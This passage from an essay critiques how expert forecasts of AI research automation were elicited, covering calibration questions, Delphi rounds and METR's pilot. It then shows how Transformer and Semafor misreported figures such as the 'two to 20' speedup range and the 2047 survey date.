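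Test questions would also have been easy to write. Field could have asked participants for 90% ranges on the time horizon of the best public model six months later, or on its score on a benchmark that companies were about to report. He would have had the results before the paper's March 2026 version came out, and readers would have known which participants had a good sense of the pace of progress.

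Cooke's method works best when the test questions resemble the real one, but nobody can write a test question about what happens after full automation, because it has never happened. Forecasting next year's benchmarks is not much like judging whether improvements compound. In a Delphi study, experts who converge after three rounds may have grown tired of disagreeing rather than been persuaded.

METR's pilot came closest to this kind of design among the earlier exercises, because its questions had deadlines and ten of its 18 forecasters had strong records. METR started from the premise that people could measure AI's research ability and still disagree about what the measurements implied. Better interviews can't remove that disagreement, but scores would show whose interpretation had held up so far.

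### "Two to 20" in the press

Results from small samples mislead most after publication, when people quote a number without the description that came with it, as with Forethought's range.

Transformer's article on automated AI research cites, in a single sentence, an estimate from "research based on interviews with AI researchers" that the pace of progress could jump "by a factor of two to 20". The original report gives this range with a warning that the researchers were highly uncertain, and describes the sample as small and biased.

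Readers of that sentence learned that the number came from interviews with AI researchers and that the jump was only a possibility. The article left out that there were five researchers, that the interviewers already knew them, that the researchers were imagining a company with 900 times its normal research labour, and that the 20 came from one person.

The article also quotes Tom Davidson, introduced as a senior fellow at Forethought, and Jared Leibowich, introduced as a superforecaster. It doesn't mention that both co-wrote the interview study. It then contrasts the interviews with "other estimates, such as Davidson's own", so a reader would reasonably think that the interviews and Davidson's estimates were separate sources.

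Davidson's estimate of a thousand-fold leap in capabilities within a year may be less dramatic than progress at 20 times the usual pace, although the article describes it as an "even more dramatic" possibility. If capabilities normally grew tenfold each year, a thousand-fold leap would be three years of progress in one, or three times the usual pace. The comparison depends on how capabilities are measured, which the article doesn't specify.

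The Transformer article does cover doubts at length. In its section on bottlenecks, Davidson calls limited compute the strongest objection to a software intelligence explosion. That was also the main finding of the interviews, but the article never connects the two, so readers see the range without the reason it isn't higher. A slightly longer sentence would have avoided most of these problems: "Five researchers whom the interviewers knew imagined a company with 900 times as much research labour, and four of them guessed that AI would progress 1.5 to 10 times as fast."

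Results from large samples can be misreported too. According to the same article, almost 3,000 researchers gave a 50% chance that AI could do "every job" better and more cheaply than humans by 2047. In the survey, that date was for every task, and the date for every occupation was 2116.

Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) calls Field's study a "survey" of 25 AI experts, which suggests a sample meant to represent a larger group. It reports that all but two said automating AI research could lead to an intelligence explosion, but the paper describes those 23 only as comfortable discussing one, "or at least speculating" about it. The difference is small, and most of them probably did think an explosion was possible. But a reader told that 23 of 25 surveyed experts said so is unlikely to guess that 16 of the transcripts contain doubts about explosive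 growth.
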